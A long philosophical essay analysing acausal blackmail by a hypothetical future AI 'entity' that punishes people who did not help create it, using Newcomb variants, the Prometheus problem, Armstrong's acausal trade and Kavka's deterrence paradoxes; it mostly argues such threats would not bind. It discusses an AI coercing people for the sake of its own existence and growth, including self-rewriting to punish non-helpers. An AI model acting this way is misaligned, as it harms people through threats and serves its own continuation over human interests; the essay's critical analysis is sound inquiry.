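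FDT and CDT agents both refuse, but only the FDT agent counts its influence on the researcher as a reason to refuse. By being an agent that refuses, it cuts the number of messages from 996 to 4. It influences the researcher's behaviour without influencing the fact that the behaviour concerns. Similarly, the target might influence the entity's policy without influencing whether the entity exists.

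The problem also gives the target a reason not to be frightened by a mere correlation between complying and being safe. Suppose that people who comply tend, for unrelated reasons, to live in times and places where nobody ever builds a hostile entity. Complying might then be good news by the standards of EDT, but it would not make her any safer.

### Acting for the sake of the past

One participant in the 2026 discussion argued that because the threat is acausal, none of the target's acts will change it. Another replied that if the entity reasons about the target correctly, her acts determine its conclusions even though they cannot change them. This participant added that the same is true of ordinary effects, since a person's acts determine what happens next but do not change it from something else that was going to happen.

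Philosophers have drawn the same distinction in discussing power over the past. According to *Accidental Necessity and Power over the Past*, the principle that no one can change the past is ambiguous. On one reading, it means only that no one can make something both true and untrue of the same moment, which holds equally for the future. In *On Ockham's Way Out*, Plantinga (1986) gives the example of Paul, who will walk out of the door at 9:21. To alter the future, Paul would have to do something beforehand that made the true sentence "Paul will walk out at 9:21" false. If he stays in his chair, the sentence was never true. So the fact that nobody can change a predictor's conclusion leaves open whether anyone has influence on it.

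Dummett (1964), in *Bringing About the Past*, asks whether a person can sensibly do something now so that something else will have happened earlier. In his example, a father hears on the radio that his son's ship sank two hours ago and that there were a few survivors, and he prays that his son was one of them. He is asking God to have saved his son at the time, not to undo a drowning. He can think this reasonable if he believes that God knew in advance that he would pray.

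A sceptic might tell the father that his son has either drowned or survived, so the prayer is either useless or unnecessary. Dummett compares this to an argument popular in London during the bombing, that you will either be killed in the raid or not, so there is no point in going to the shelter. The fatalist starts from "you will not be killed" and infers that you will not be killed even if you take no precautions. That follows in a loose sense of "if", but in the same sense it can also be true that you will be killed if you take no precautions, since both statements hold whenever you are in fact going to take them. The precautions may be what saves you. Dummett argues that anyone who accepts this reply to the fatalist must also let the father use it against the sceptic.

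The reply removes an objection to the prayer, but it gives no evidence that the prayer works. For that, Dummett imagines a tribe whose young men travel for two days, hunt lions for two days and spend two days coming home. Their chief dances for all six days to make them brave, including the last two, when the hunt is over. The evidence seems to support him, because when a chief stopped after four days, the young men turned out to have been cowards. He reasons that his dancing makes it more likely that they were brave, and that he is able to dance, so he has every reason to go on.

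A follower of EDT would reason this way, but evidential blackmail shows what the reasoning lacks. Once the trading agent has the message, paying is perfectly correlated with a good outcome, and the agent is also able to pay. A trial would reveal the difference. If the agent paid or refused at random many times, the rate of scandals would stay at 0.4%. If the chief danced or rested at random and the young men's courage still matched, he would have better reason to think that it depended on him. Dummett proposes a harsher test, in which the chief has to dance when he already knows that the young men were cowards. If he succeeds, the dance plainly doesn't guarantee courage. If he finds himself inexplicably unable to dance, courage seems to make the dancing possible rather than the reverse. Even so, his case could survive a few dances that didn't match courage, because he needs only a good correlation.

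Left to himself, the chief stops dancing once the observers come home and report. He knows they might be lying, but he thinks this so unlikely that a dance would barely affect the odds. This suggests that a person can sensibly act for the sake of a past outcome only while she does not know what it was. Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, argues instead that the idea of intentionally bringing about the past makes sense without this limit on the agent's knowledge.

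An agent who learns what a predictor has forecast can set out to do the opposite. To remain accurate, the predictor must either hide her forecast or foresee how the agent would respond to learning it. Max Black used similar reasoning in 1956 to argue that a later event cannot cause an earlier one, because once the earlier event has happened, somebody can prevent the later one.

In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, such a predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it there, will take that box alone. If the agent sees the million, a follower of EDT now takes both boxes, as a follower of CDT does, because the choice provides no further evidence about the contents. A follower of FDT takes only the second box, which MacDermott and colleagues attribute to FDT being updateless. A follower of EDT, unlike a follower of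 FDT, therefore agrees with the chief that there is no point in acting for an outcome one already knows.

The target, by contrast, knows that the entity will exist but not how it will behave. Even by the chief's standard, knowing that it will exist gives her no reason to think it pointless to try to influence how it behaves.

Plantinga addresses the old worry that if God has always known what Paul will do, Paul is not free to do anything else. Following the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, he divides facts about the past into hard and soft. "Paul mowed his lawn in 1981" is a hard fact because it is strictly about the past. If God cannot be mistaken, "Eighty years ago, God believed that Paul would mow his lawn in 1999" is a soft fact, because it guarantees something about 1999, which was still in the future when Plantinga wrote. Paul can choose not to mow, and if he did, God would never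 have held that belief.

This doesn't help much with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Her forecast does not guarantee the agent's choice, so by Plantinga's reasoning it is presumably a hard fact that she made it. He thinks Ockham would have said that nobody can act in such a way that a hard fact would have been false, though Plantinga himself does not accept that restriction. Even without it, the power he describes is weaker than influence. Once the message has arrived, it is true in a sense that if the trading agent refused, there would have been a scandal, but the agent still has no influence on whether there is one.

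These puzzles about the past bear more directly on the entity than on the target, because the entity has to decide whether to punish a choice somebody made long ago. While discussing the father's prayer, Dummett mentions the possibility of doing something so that another person will have known about it in advance and acted on that knowledge. He does not develop the idea, but Bob would be attempting exactly this if he punished Alice so that she would have foreseen it and left him the money. Unlike the father, Bob already knows the outcome he is trying to influence.

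The last three columns of the table show what each theory recommends or, for the entity, what the target should take into account under that theory.

| Case | Does the other party's existence depend on the choice? | Does its behaviour? | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's predictor** | No | EDT and FDT: yes. CDT: no | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| **Predictor with transparent boxes, million visible** | No | FDT: yes. CDT and EDT: no | Take both boxes | Take both boxes | Take one box |
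| **Copy in the prisoner's dilemma** | No | EDT and FDT: yes. CDT: no | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Researcher in evidential blackmail, message received** | No | FDT: yes, whether he writes. CDT and EDT: no, he has already written | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| **Entity that will exist anyway** | No | All three: yes, if it reacts to what she did. EDT and FDT: its policy may also depend on her choice | What her act will cause it to do | Also what her choice indicates about its policy | Also how its policy responds to a model of her reasoning |

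## Whether a created being has reason to act for the sake of its own creation

The main objection to Roko's argument in 2010 was that an entity which already exists gains nothing by punishing past choices. This objection fails only if the entity has a reason to act as people predicted it would, even though it has already gained everything it could from their prediction. Several puzzles in decision theory are about whether an agent can have such a reason. In the simplest, the agent has received money because of the prediction, while in the others she exists because of it.

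### Choosing a policy before looking

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* discusses the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The left-hand box holds $1,000. The right-hand box holds $1 million only if a very good but imperfect predictor, a demon, predicted that the person would take only that box. The problem is whether a woman who sees the million should leave the $1,000 behind.

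Schwarz thinks she should take both boxes, because whatever she sees in the right-hand box, taking both gets her $1,000 more. He accepts that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million, while most people who take both leave with $1,000.

An updateless agent leaves the $1,000 even though she is certain the million is there. She values each policy by the probabilities as they stood before she saw anything, and she follows the best one even after she knows more. Suppose the demon predicts what each person would do on seeing the million, and is right 99% of the time. Someone whose policy is to take only the right-hand box when it is full, and both boxes when it is empty, will find it full 99% of the time, so her policy is worth $990,010 on average. Someone who always takes both boxes will find the million only 1% of the time, so her policy is worth $11,000 on average.

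A puzzle called counterfactual mugging makes this way of choosing harder to accept. Omega, a truthful and very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth an expected $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). But once the agent has seen the coin land tails, paying costs her $100 and she will never get the reward. *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes cases in which the deciding agent gains from cases like this one, in which the gains go to other possible selves that she no longer believes exist.

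For the entity, its own existence corresponds to the visible million, and what it would lose by punishing corresponds to the $1,000. The earlier formula for *G*, the gain from a policy of punishing, was based on this updateless view. The one large difference is that a person who finds the box empty still exists and can wish she had been someone else, whereas an entity that nobody creates can't wish for anything.

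### The Prometheus problem

*You're in Newcomb's Box* (HonoreDB, 2011), a LessWrong post, describes a problem in which the prize is the agent's own existence. Omega shows the agent two boxes, each containing $100. She may take both boxes or only Box B, and there will be no other consequences. Before she chooses, Omega tells her that a god called Prometheus created her. From a large set of blueprints for human embryos, Prometheus created those he guessed would grow into people who take only Box B in this situation, and he filed the others away. His foresight was very strong but not perfect.

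The agent can now have $200 or $100, and she exists either way. A follower of CDT takes both boxes. So does a follower of EDT, because her choice can't be evidence about whether she exists when she already knows that she does.

An updateless agent who ignores even the fact that she exists gets a different answer. Suppose that Prometheus is right about 99% of blueprints and that existing is worth $1,000,000 to her, apart from the money in the boxes. A blueprint for someone who takes one box then has a 99% chance of producing a life worth $1,000,100, for an expected value of $990,099. A blueprint for someone who takes both has a 1% chance of producing a life worth $1,000,200, for an expected value of $10,002. By this reckoning she should take only one box, giving up $100 for the sake of her own creation.

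Many commenters on the post found this absurd. One pointed out that people who take both boxes and people who take one all exist, but the first group get $200 each and the second get $100. There will be fewer people who take both, because Prometheus is biased against them, but they end up with more money. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, by contrast, people who take one box end up richer.

A commenter called wedrifid replied that Prometheus grants life in the same way that Newcomb's predictor grants the million, so existence is part of the prize. On this view, the people who take both boxes appear to win only because Prometheus decided not to create the many who lost, so they are missing from the comparison.

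Whether those missing people count as losers depends on what one values. HonoreDB noted that some readers would hate to stop existing but would not mind never having existed. Another commenter suggested that people who want the greatest total welfare should take one box, since that policy leads to more people existing, while those who want the highest average should take both. Two people could therefore agree on how to choose in the Prometheus problem and still disagree about what to do, unlike in Newcomb's problem, where everyone prefers a million dollars to a thousand and the dispute is only about how to choose.

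One commenter tried to show that even an updateless agent should take both boxes. The commenter argued that such an agent should consider all the copies of herself who face the choice, and each of them gets $200 by taking both. The copies whom Prometheus never created get nothing whatever she does. The commenter then noticed that this argument wrongly treats the number of copies as fixed, when it depends on what Prometheus predicted. The same assumption would lead the agent to take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem.

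How Prometheus makes his predictions also matters. If he runs a conscious simulation of each person, the agent can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. Taking both boxes might then cause Prometheus to reject her blueprint, and even a follower of CDT would see that as a reason against taking both if she wanted a real copy of herself to exist. But if he looks only for some inherited trait that makes people greedy, his prediction doesn't depend on her reasoning, and a follower of FDT would have no reason to leave the $100.

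### A bargain with evolution

HonoreDB posed the Prometheus problem to set up a second argument with an unwelcome conclusion. Natural selection, which HonoreDB calls Azathoth after a mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, also created each of us, and it favours designs that leave many descendants. If an agent should leave $100 behind because Prometheus made her on that understanding, it seems she should also have as many children as possible, and cheat or do worse whenever that would help. HonoreDB did not want anyone to act on this argument and asked readers to refute it.

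The most direct reply was that evolution makes no predictions about anyone. People exist because their ancestors reproduced, and deciding against having children does not make someone less likely to have been born. Parents fit the argument better, since they can have expectations about a child. A commenter imagined a mother who had a baby only because she was 99.9% certain that it would grow up to support the Boston Celtics. The child hates the team, and the commenter thought it insane that he should have to support it because he values his existence.

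HonoreDB answered that a predictor need not have a model of the agent. Suppose Omega finds the previous player who most resembles the agent, and puts the million in the box if that player took only one box. The agent would still seem to have a reason to take only one box herself. Evolution might work like this, with the agent's parents as the previous players.

Another commenter worked through the comparison, assuming a 95% chance that a person makes the same choice as her parents. If she did not know what they had chosen, she would be facing a predictor who was right 95% of the time, and she should take one box. But she knows that her parents had children, because she exists, so the "prediction" was in her favour and the box is certainly full. The 5% of people who choose differently from their parents keep the million and get the extra $1,000 as well.

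HonoreDB objected that the same reasoning would lead her to take both boxes whenever they are transparent. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks an agent should leave the $1,000 in that case. Two commenters who wanted to resist evolution without giving up that view eventually found a better explanation. One of them imagined a God who predicts that everyone will take one box and therefore fills every box. An agent can safely take both from this God because the God would have made the same prediction whatever sort of person she was. Her knowledge of the prediction doesn't explain why this is safe, since she also knows the prediction in Schwarz's version.

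Another commenter argued that the evolution problem has the same structure as the smoking lesion problem, not Newcomb's problem. In the smoking lesion problem, deciding to smoke is a sign of a lesion that causes cancer, but smoking does not cause the cancer. The commenter compared smoking to defying one's evolutionary drives, and the lesion to genes that encourage such defiance and so make it less likely that one's ancestors had children. A decision theory that recommends smoking, and taking one box in Newcomb's problem, therefore has no difficulty with the evolution problem.

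Someone replied that the lesion produces only an urge, which a person can notice and set aside, whereas a gene's survival depends on what its carriers finally decide. If a gene affects how people reason about having children, then changing the result of that reasoning would also change what the ancestors did. The counterargument was that the ancestors carried the gene, whatever it does, and had children anyway. A person's decision affects whether she passes on her genes, but not whether she inherited them.

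The comparison with the lesion seems right for real people. Their ancestors never considered an argument about Azathoth, so a decision based on that argument does not reproduce any of their ancestors' reasoning. As another commenter put it, a decision could be linked to past evolution only if it rested on considerations simple enough for one's ancestors to have had too.

The entity's position could resemble either problem, depending on why people built it. If they built it because they had worked out that it would punish those who refused, then its existence depended on a model of its policy, as in the Prometheus problem. If they built it for profit or out of curiosity, its existence didn't depend on its policy on punishment. Most large projects have many contributors with mixed motives, so the entity could owe its existence to a policy of punishing only to the extent that some contributors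 acted out of fear of punishment and that their fear depended on what the entity would actually do.

### Having children because one's father did

Schwarz objects to FDT with a similar case. A man wonders whether to have children. He is sure they would make his life miserable, but he would much rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children. A follower of CDT in his place takes his own birth for granted, stays childless and has a much better life.

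Heighn's *Defending Functional Decision Theory* gives the fullest reply. Heighn supposes that a life without children is worth $1,000,000, that a life with them is worth $100,000, and that the father's decision matches the son's 99% of the time if both follow FDT. For a son who follows FDT, having children is then worth 99% of $100,000, or $99,000, and not having them is worth 1% of $1,000,000, or $10,000. A son who follows CDT compares $100,000 with $1,000,000. Heighn argues that the two sons face different problems, because only the FDT son's existence depends on his own decision procedure, and that it is therefore unfair to judge FDT by how much better the CDT son does.

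Heighn offers two other versions of the case, but only one is sound. In the flawed version, the father follows CDT, and Heighn claims that a son who follows FDT then enjoys a happy, childless life while a son who follows CDT almost certainly never exists. But a father who follows CDT would avoid having children whichever theory his son was going to follow, so neither son is likely to exist. In the sound version, the father follows whatever procedure the son follows. Families that follow FDT then go on existing, miserably, while families that follow CDT almost always die out, so FDT does better if existing miserably is better than not existing.

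This answers Schwarz's claim that followers of FDT do worse, since one can choose the father so that they do better. It doesn't answer the underlying complaint that FDT tells a living man to ruin his life to secure something he already has. A commenter on Heighn's post objected that the man already exists, and argued that one can say FDT wins only if one cares about how many branches of reality one exists in, which is arguably a matter of preference. The blogger omnizoid, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, accepts that some kinds of agent do better on average but denies that this settles what an agent should rationally do.

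Some of the comments on Schwarz's own post question whether the case is possible. If children made the father miserable, he presumably had them because his own father had faced the same choice, and so on back through the generations. But the chain must begin with a man whose existence did not depend on such a choice, and according to FDT, he should have stayed childless. Schwarz replied that he never meant the link between father and son to be certain, and that the son needs only some reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. This keeps the case possible, but the more carefully the son thinks about how the chain could have started, the less reason he has to believe that his father's decision was the same as his.

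The entity does not face this regress, because people made the prediction, so no earlier entity has to have punished anyone for the same reason. It would also give up far less than the man in Schwarz's case, who gives up nine-tenths of what his life is worth to him. But the same complaint applies to it, since it would be making a sacrifice for something it already has.

### Insurance that arrives too late

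Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, turns this complaint into an argument. He accepts FDT's answer to Newcomb's problem because it is profitable. Even a follower of CDT would gain by becoming a one-boxer before the prediction is made. He then asks whether profit can also justify a bargain about an agent's own existence.

Suppose an agent first hears of counterfactual mugging when Omega tells her that the coin has landed tails. If she had thought about such cases earlier, she would have done well to become someone who pays, but paying now would only lose her $100. In another version, the request for money depends on whether 17 × 19 = 323. She may not know at first, and could commit to paying before she works it out. Armstrong thinks she would do better to do the multiplication, find that the equation is true, and keep her money.

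An agent can prepare for such cases if it expects to meet them, but it can't prepare for the question of whether it will exist, because it can't do anything until it exists. Armstrong imagines Omega telling someone that there was a 50% chance that a person with radically different values would have been born in her place. Before either existed, an agreement that whoever was born would partly serve the other's values might have suited both. But Armstrong writes that "never-existence insurance always arrives too late," because once she exists, she would be giving something up for a person who never will.

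Armstrong discusses agreements with agents that never exist, whereas the target is a real person who lived before the entity. But the timing is the same. In the supposed bargain, the entity punishes those who refused and in return gets a better chance of being created. By the time it exists, it has either already received that benefit or didn't need it. *Reframing LessWrong Style Decision Theory as Commitment* describes updateless choices as something like "cooperating with your past self". A person who pays Omega can think of herself as cooperating with the person she was before the coin landed, but the entity had no earlier self that wanted to be created.

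The argument shows only that an entity which does not already care about the bargain has no reason to start caring. It would not persuade an entity that was updateless about its own creation from the beginning, because that entity would not measure profit from the present moment. Whether anything would create such an entity depends on when and how agents acquire commitments.

Such an entity would also have to explain why it ignores some facts about itself and not others. If it chooses as though it didn't know that it would exist, then for all it knows, a mind with different values might have existed instead. Should it choose for that mind's benefit as well? It could reply that it ignores what it has observed but keeps its values. That position is consistent, but much more specific than a general rule of choosing as if from before one's creation.

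One of the three exceptions Armstrong allows is that the entity may be unsure whether it is real or part of a simulation run to decide whether to create it. A simulated entity could gain from the bargain. With the values used earlier (*V* = 1,000, *k* = 1 and *d* = 0.01), suppose that punishing inside the simulation would certainly make the target comply instead of refusing, and that the entity would lose as much by punishing there as in reality. The entity would then gain 10 if it was in the simulation, so punishing would be worthwhile if it thought the chance of this was above 10%. If it valued existing a billion times as much as avoiding the loss from punishing, one chance in ten million would be enough.

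These figures overstate the danger in the target's case. A person who wonders what a future mind might do is not running a conscious simulation of it, and the entity has little reason to suspect that it exists only in her head. The exception does not apply when *d* is zero, because persuading her to comply would not make the entity's creation more likely.

Another exception is a large network of agents who have committed to honouring bargains of this kind and who enforce them on everyone else. An existing agent could then benefit from honouring these bargains, because it would avoid the network's penalties. Armstrong says this leaves his argument intact, because the agent's motive is now an ordinary one. The network would support the threat only if it wanted the entity to punish people like the target, and a network with the power to enforce bargains could just as well forbid blackmail.

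The remaining exception is an agent that cares about what happens in other worlds, as real as this one, in which it never came to exist. If such worlds exist, the agent could have reason to make bargains that affect them. Armstrong regards this as ordinary acausal trade, the same in principle as trade with a part of our own world too distant to reach.

### Wanting to exist in more worlds

The questioner in the 2026 exchange relied on something like this last exception, arguing that even an entity certain to exist in this world could want to raise the proportion of all worlds in which it exists. If so, existing here would not give it everything it wants from being created.

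Whether an entity has reason to act for the sake of its own creation depends on what it values. Many agents want to go on existing without wanting more worlds to contain something like them. Commenters on the Prometheus problem differed widely about this. One wrote that, since everyone already exists somewhere in the multiverse, all that remains is to increase one's share of it. Another was content to exist less often. The questioner had argued that existing helps a mind achieve almost any goal, but this gives an entity a reason to want to exist in other worlds only if its goals extend to them. A machine that wants paperclips everywhere might care about worlds it can never reach, while one that wants to control its own surroundings would not.

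It is also unclear what a share of worlds is. If every possible world exists, then the worlds where people comply and those where they refuse all exist already, and no one's choice changes which worlds there are. A claim about a larger share requires a way to weight worlds differently and a reason to think that people's choices affect the total weight of the worlds containing the entity. Someone who accepts acausal influence could say that her choice determines what her counterparts in similar worlds do. That may be right, but it is another disputed assumption.

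Suppose all this is granted, and that someone in the target's position faces her choice in 1,000 equally weighted worlds. The entity exists in 600 of them whatever she does, never exists in 390, and exists in the remaining 10 only if she complies. Suppose also that she would always refuse without a policy of punishing, that the policy makes her comply in a fifth of each group, and that *V* and *k* are 1,000 and 1 as before. The policy then brings the entity into existence in 2 more worlds, which gains it 2,000. The entity has to punish her in 480 worlds, which loses it 480. An entity that cares about all the worlds equally therefore gains 1,520 overall.

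An entity that cares only about its own world gets none of the 2,000, so it only loses by punishing. One that also cares about other worlds has reason to punish only if it gives benefits there at least 24% of the weight it gives its own losses. Even then, the benefit arises only if people in the 10 worlds can predict what the entity does in the 480.

Even with the questioner's reply, the whole benefit in the calculation comes from the 10 worlds where the target's choice decides whether the entity exists. If there are no such worlds, the entity exists in the same number of worlds whether she complies or refuses, so caring about its share gives it no reason to threaten her. The target in the opening case is therefore safe from this version of the threat if the entity's existence is independent of her choice in every world where someone like her faces it. Knowing only that the entity is bound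 to exist in her own world does not protect her, because the choice of someone like her may decide whether it exists in another.

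## What would bind an existing entity to its threat

A reputation for punishing people who refuse might make an entity's creation more likely, but something still has to hold the entity to its threat after the threat has worked or failed. The target also has to expect something different from a committed entity than she would from an uncommitted one. And she has to be able to tell a real commitment from a bluff, which is harder than guessing the entity's general character. She might be right that it is ruthless and still not know whether it would use resources on a punishment that brings it nothing.

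### Commitments that reach only forward

An agent that follows CDT can foresee that CDT will lead it to a worse result. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that knows somebody is about to copy it and make it play the prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If it keeps following CDT, both defect and it gets a payoff of 1. If it rewrites its program before the copying so that it will cooperate, the copy inherits the change, both cooperate, and it gets 2. The rewriting causes the better result, so CDT recommends it.

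Now suppose the agent misses this chance, but each of the two programs gets another after the copying. CDT then advises against the change, although the game and the agent's preferences are the same. The other program already exists, so a program that alters itself has no effect on it. Neither program changes, and each gets 1.

More generally, an agent that follows CDT would choose to become one that judges all its later decisions by what its choice of program can cause from the moment of the rewrite onwards. It would then do well only against predictors who study it after the rewrite. Suppose one Newcomb predictor examines the agent's program on Monday, the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, and another predictor examines the new program on Wednesday. The agent takes one box from Wednesday's predictor and can expect $990,000. It takes both boxes from Monday's predictor, because nothing it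 did on Tuesday could affect her forecast. A good predictor would have foreseen that the rewritten agent would take both of her boxes, so it can expect only $11,000 from her.

People who guess at the entity's behaviour before it exists are in the same position as Monday's predictor. In the earlier example where compliance raised the chance of creation by one percentage point, a policy of punishing was worth 1.6 to the entity, calculated from before its creation. But by the time the entity can first adopt the policy, it gains nothing from punishing and loses 1 for each person it punishes. An entity that starts with CDT therefore has no reason to bind itself, much as Armstrong's insurance against never existing comes too late. This limit protects the target, but Soares and Fallenstein regard it as a defect because a blackmailer who has read the agent's original program can exploit it.

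It does not protect everyone. While people were still deciding whether to help the entity grow, a weak early version of it might rewrite itself into something that punishes those who don't help, and let them find out. This could influence them in the ordinary causal way, but the threat would serve the entity's growth, not its creation.

A forum user once tried to rescue Roko's argument by supposing that the entity commits to its threat before it looks up what each person did. A person's choice would then be fixed but unknown to the entity, like the contents of a closed box. This makes no difference to an entity that follows CDT, because committing can't change a past choice, whether or not the entity has looked it up. An entity that follows EDT might treat its own resolve to punish as evidence that the person foresaw it and complied. But that evidence could give it a reason to commit only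 if it concerned something the entity did not yet know, such as whether the person had left it money. The entity knows that it exists in this world even before it looks anything up, so its resolve gives it no new evidence of that.

### Whether the entity would be fully updateless

In the 2026 discussion, the questioner said that acausal blackmail would be useful to a powerful mind whatever its goals. A participant replied with the same point about timing, that an agent which starts with CDT has an incentive to become one that makes acausal deals, but only deals that begin in its future. The questioner called such an agent "past causal, future timeless" and gave two reasons to expect a fully timeless one instead. It might have learned timeless decision theory before it became powerful, and would then have no reason to go back to CDT. Or it might start with CDT and realise that adopting the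 timeless theory could increase the proportion of possible worlds in which it existed.

The participant answered that learning about a theory does not mean adopting it, and that CDT does not consider possible worlds in this way. The questioner thought a superintelligence would be strangely limited if it ignored, for example, the many branches of the universe in one interpretation of quantum mechanics. The participant replied that those branches are different from the possibilities that timeless decision theory compares. This seems right, because an agent can care about every branch and still follow CDT. It will count only the effects of its acts, and its acts have no effects in branches that have already split from its own.

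The questioner had a better argument about how such agents would arise. The participant had granted that a highly effective agent could reason timelessly and approve of its own reasoning, but denied that an agent would reason this way unless someone designed it to. The questioner asked what process would produce the forward-looking agent without also producing the timeless one. A forward-looking agent can expect $1,001,000 in total from the predictors of Monday and Wednesday, while an agent that takes one box from both can expect $1,980,000. Anyone who tested many agents on these predictors and kept the richest would end up with timeless ones.

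However, no such test would reward an agent for punishing people over its own creation, because every agent in the test already exists and the punishment would only lower its results. Testing might produce an agent that takes one box from Monday's predictor and applies the same reasoning to its own creation, but it might equally produce one that applies that reasoning only to money. The participant is right about an entity that works out its own decision rule starting from CDT, but the questioner is right that the entity could get its rule in some other way. Even then, the argument gives no reason to expect that the rule would include a commitment to punish.

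### Carrying out a threat that has failed

A pressing question during the Cold War was whether it makes sense to carry out a threat that has already failed. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It cannot rely on bluffing, because its rival would probably learn the truth through leaks or espionage. But if the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people and might endanger the human race. Kavka concludes that the nation would be right to form the intention to retaliate but wrong to act on it.

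He reaches this conclusion because an intention can have effects of its own. An intention usually matters only because of the act it leads to. But the intention to retaliate influences the rival whether or not the nation ever retaliates, and if it deters the rival, the nation never has occasion to retaliate. The nation's reasons for having the intention are therefore separate from its reasons for carrying it out.

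A leader who is both rational and good knows that he would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate when the time came, so he cannot sincerely intend to do it, however firmly he pledges to himself that he will. Kavka calls him "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". He would have to become a worse person to form the intention, perhaps through a programme of re-education that left him caring more about revenge than about innocent lives. Kavka argues that even this could be the right thing to do.

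The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, arguing in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that if it is rational for a nation to form the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to act on it. This is because a nation that decides to make the threat has already allowed for the chance that it will fail and the cost of retaliating, and has still found the policy worthwhile. Dworkin took a similar view of what is permissible in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), where he held that someone who may legitimately make a threat needs no separate justification for carrying it out. David Lewis sided with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains*, though he admired most of Gauthier's paper. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's calculation made sense only if a prior commitment ensured that the threatener would follow through.

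Brams and Kilgour's objection is strong. If Gauthier's calculation requires an existing commitment, it cannot also create that commitment. Even if Gauthier was right, his argument would not apply to an entity that starts with CDT. The nation forms its intention while its rival is still deciding whether to attack, but by the time the entity can form any intention, the people it might have influenced have already complied or refused. Intending to punish them would gain it nothing, so the intention would not be rational and could not make punishing rational. Only an entity that was updateless from the start could use the argument.

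Gauthier later stopped applying the argument to threats. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) describes two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The first needs the second's help now, and will get it only if he sincerely assures the second that he will help in return. The first farmer is retiring to Florida after this harvest, so he will gain nothing by keeping his word. But if he thought this was a good enough reason to break it, he could not give a sincere assurance, and he would have to harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that the farmer should judge giving the assurance and keeping it as a single course of action, which is the best he can choose.

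MacIntosh (2013) writes in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* that Gauthier's 1984 theory supposedly covered both assurances and threats of retaliation, whereas his 1994 theory covered only assurances. The difference in payoffs between the two matters. Suppose the help is worth 3 to the first farmer and returning it costs him 1. If he keeps his word, he is still 2 better off than if he had never given his word, but someone who carries out a failed threat at a cost of 1 is 1 worse off than if he had never made it.

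Soares and Fallenstein name *Assure and Threaten* as a forerunner of updateless decision theory. The usual updateless agent makes no exception for threats, and would carry one out if that policy had looked best beforehand. But the exception in *Assure and Threaten* shows that a person can accept the case for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and for keeping agreements that are no longer useful, without accepting that a rational agent must carry out failed threats.

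MacIntosh proposes instead that the agent first revise its aims. A nation that came to value retaliation for its own sake could retaliate without difficulty. This resembles the self-corruption Kavka describes, though MacIntosh offers it as a theory of what is rational. An entity that revised its aims this way would become a committed entity. But one that starts with CDT would have no more reason to revise its aims than to form the intention to retaliate.

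### Whether the target could recognise a bluff

Kavka's paradoxes arise only if the rival would see through a bluff. This might happen, for example, if the threatener is a poor liar or a group that must decide collectively, or if the rival is shrewd and knows the threatener well. Otherwise, Kavka thinks, bluffing will usually be promising, and the paradoxical cases will be rare. An entity that does not exist yet is about as far from these examples as a threatener could be, because it has no face to read and no officials who might leak its plans.

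One participant in the 2026 discussion replied to the questioner by raising the same difficulty Yudkowsky had seen in 2014, that the entity does best if it bluffs and people believe it. Real punishment would be worthwhile for the entity only if a person could model it well enough to tell when it would have to follow through and when it could safely pretend. The participant thought that nobody could build such a model by "handwavy philosophy", a phrase used in the discussion, and that the entity would know this.

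Suppose that, in the earlier model, the target complies 40% of the time if she expects to be punished for refusing, and never otherwise. Suppose also that she has a 50% chance of expecting punishment, whether or not the entity would really punish her. She then complies 20% of the time with either kind of entity, so *q* and *q*₀ are both 0.2. With the other values as before (*d* = 0.01, *V* = 1,000, *k* = 1 and *p* = 0.5), her compliance is worth 2 to either entity. The one that punishes also has an expected loss of 0.4 from carrying out its threat, and gains nothing by doing so.

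The questioner answered that high accuracy might not be necessary. The questioner recalled Yudkowsky once suggesting that it would be rational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a paperclip maximiser from another universe, which nobody could model in detail. Elsewhere in the discussion, the questioner compared the entity to a chess program. People cannot predict a strong program's moves, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will usually value a queen above a pawn.

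The questioner is right about the accuracy required. If the target expected punishment 55% of the time from an entity that would punish, and 45% of the time from one that would not, *q* would be 0.22 and *q*₀ would be 0.18. The entity would then gain an extra 0.4 from the threat and lose 0.39 by punishing, so punishing would just be worthwhile. If existing were worth a billion times what the entity loses by punishing, a difference of about one in ten million would be enough. The participant evidently expected the difference to be far smaller than that, and recalled Soares's earlier argument that a superintelligence could get the relevant probability below one in 10²⁴. Neither figure comes from a measurement.

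The target's accuracy in recognising a real threat matters for other demands too. If the entity wanted money and her accuracy were only this good (55% against 45%), the money would have to be worth 19.5 times the cost of punishing her. In the earlier example, where she never complied without a real threat, it had to be worth only 4 times that cost.

But it is hard to see where even a small difference would come from. The chess comparison shows that someone can predict what a powerful mind wants without knowing how it works. But an entity that punishes and one that bluffs both want people to believe the threat, so a target who reasons from what the entity wants will expect the same thing in either case. The comparison with the paperclip maximiser doesn't help either, because the two players there face the same choice, and each can hope that whatever persuades one will persuade the other. Here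 the target is deciding whether to comply, while the entity is deciding whether to punish. However well she follows its reasoning, the entity can also reason that she would never know whether it had carried out the threat.

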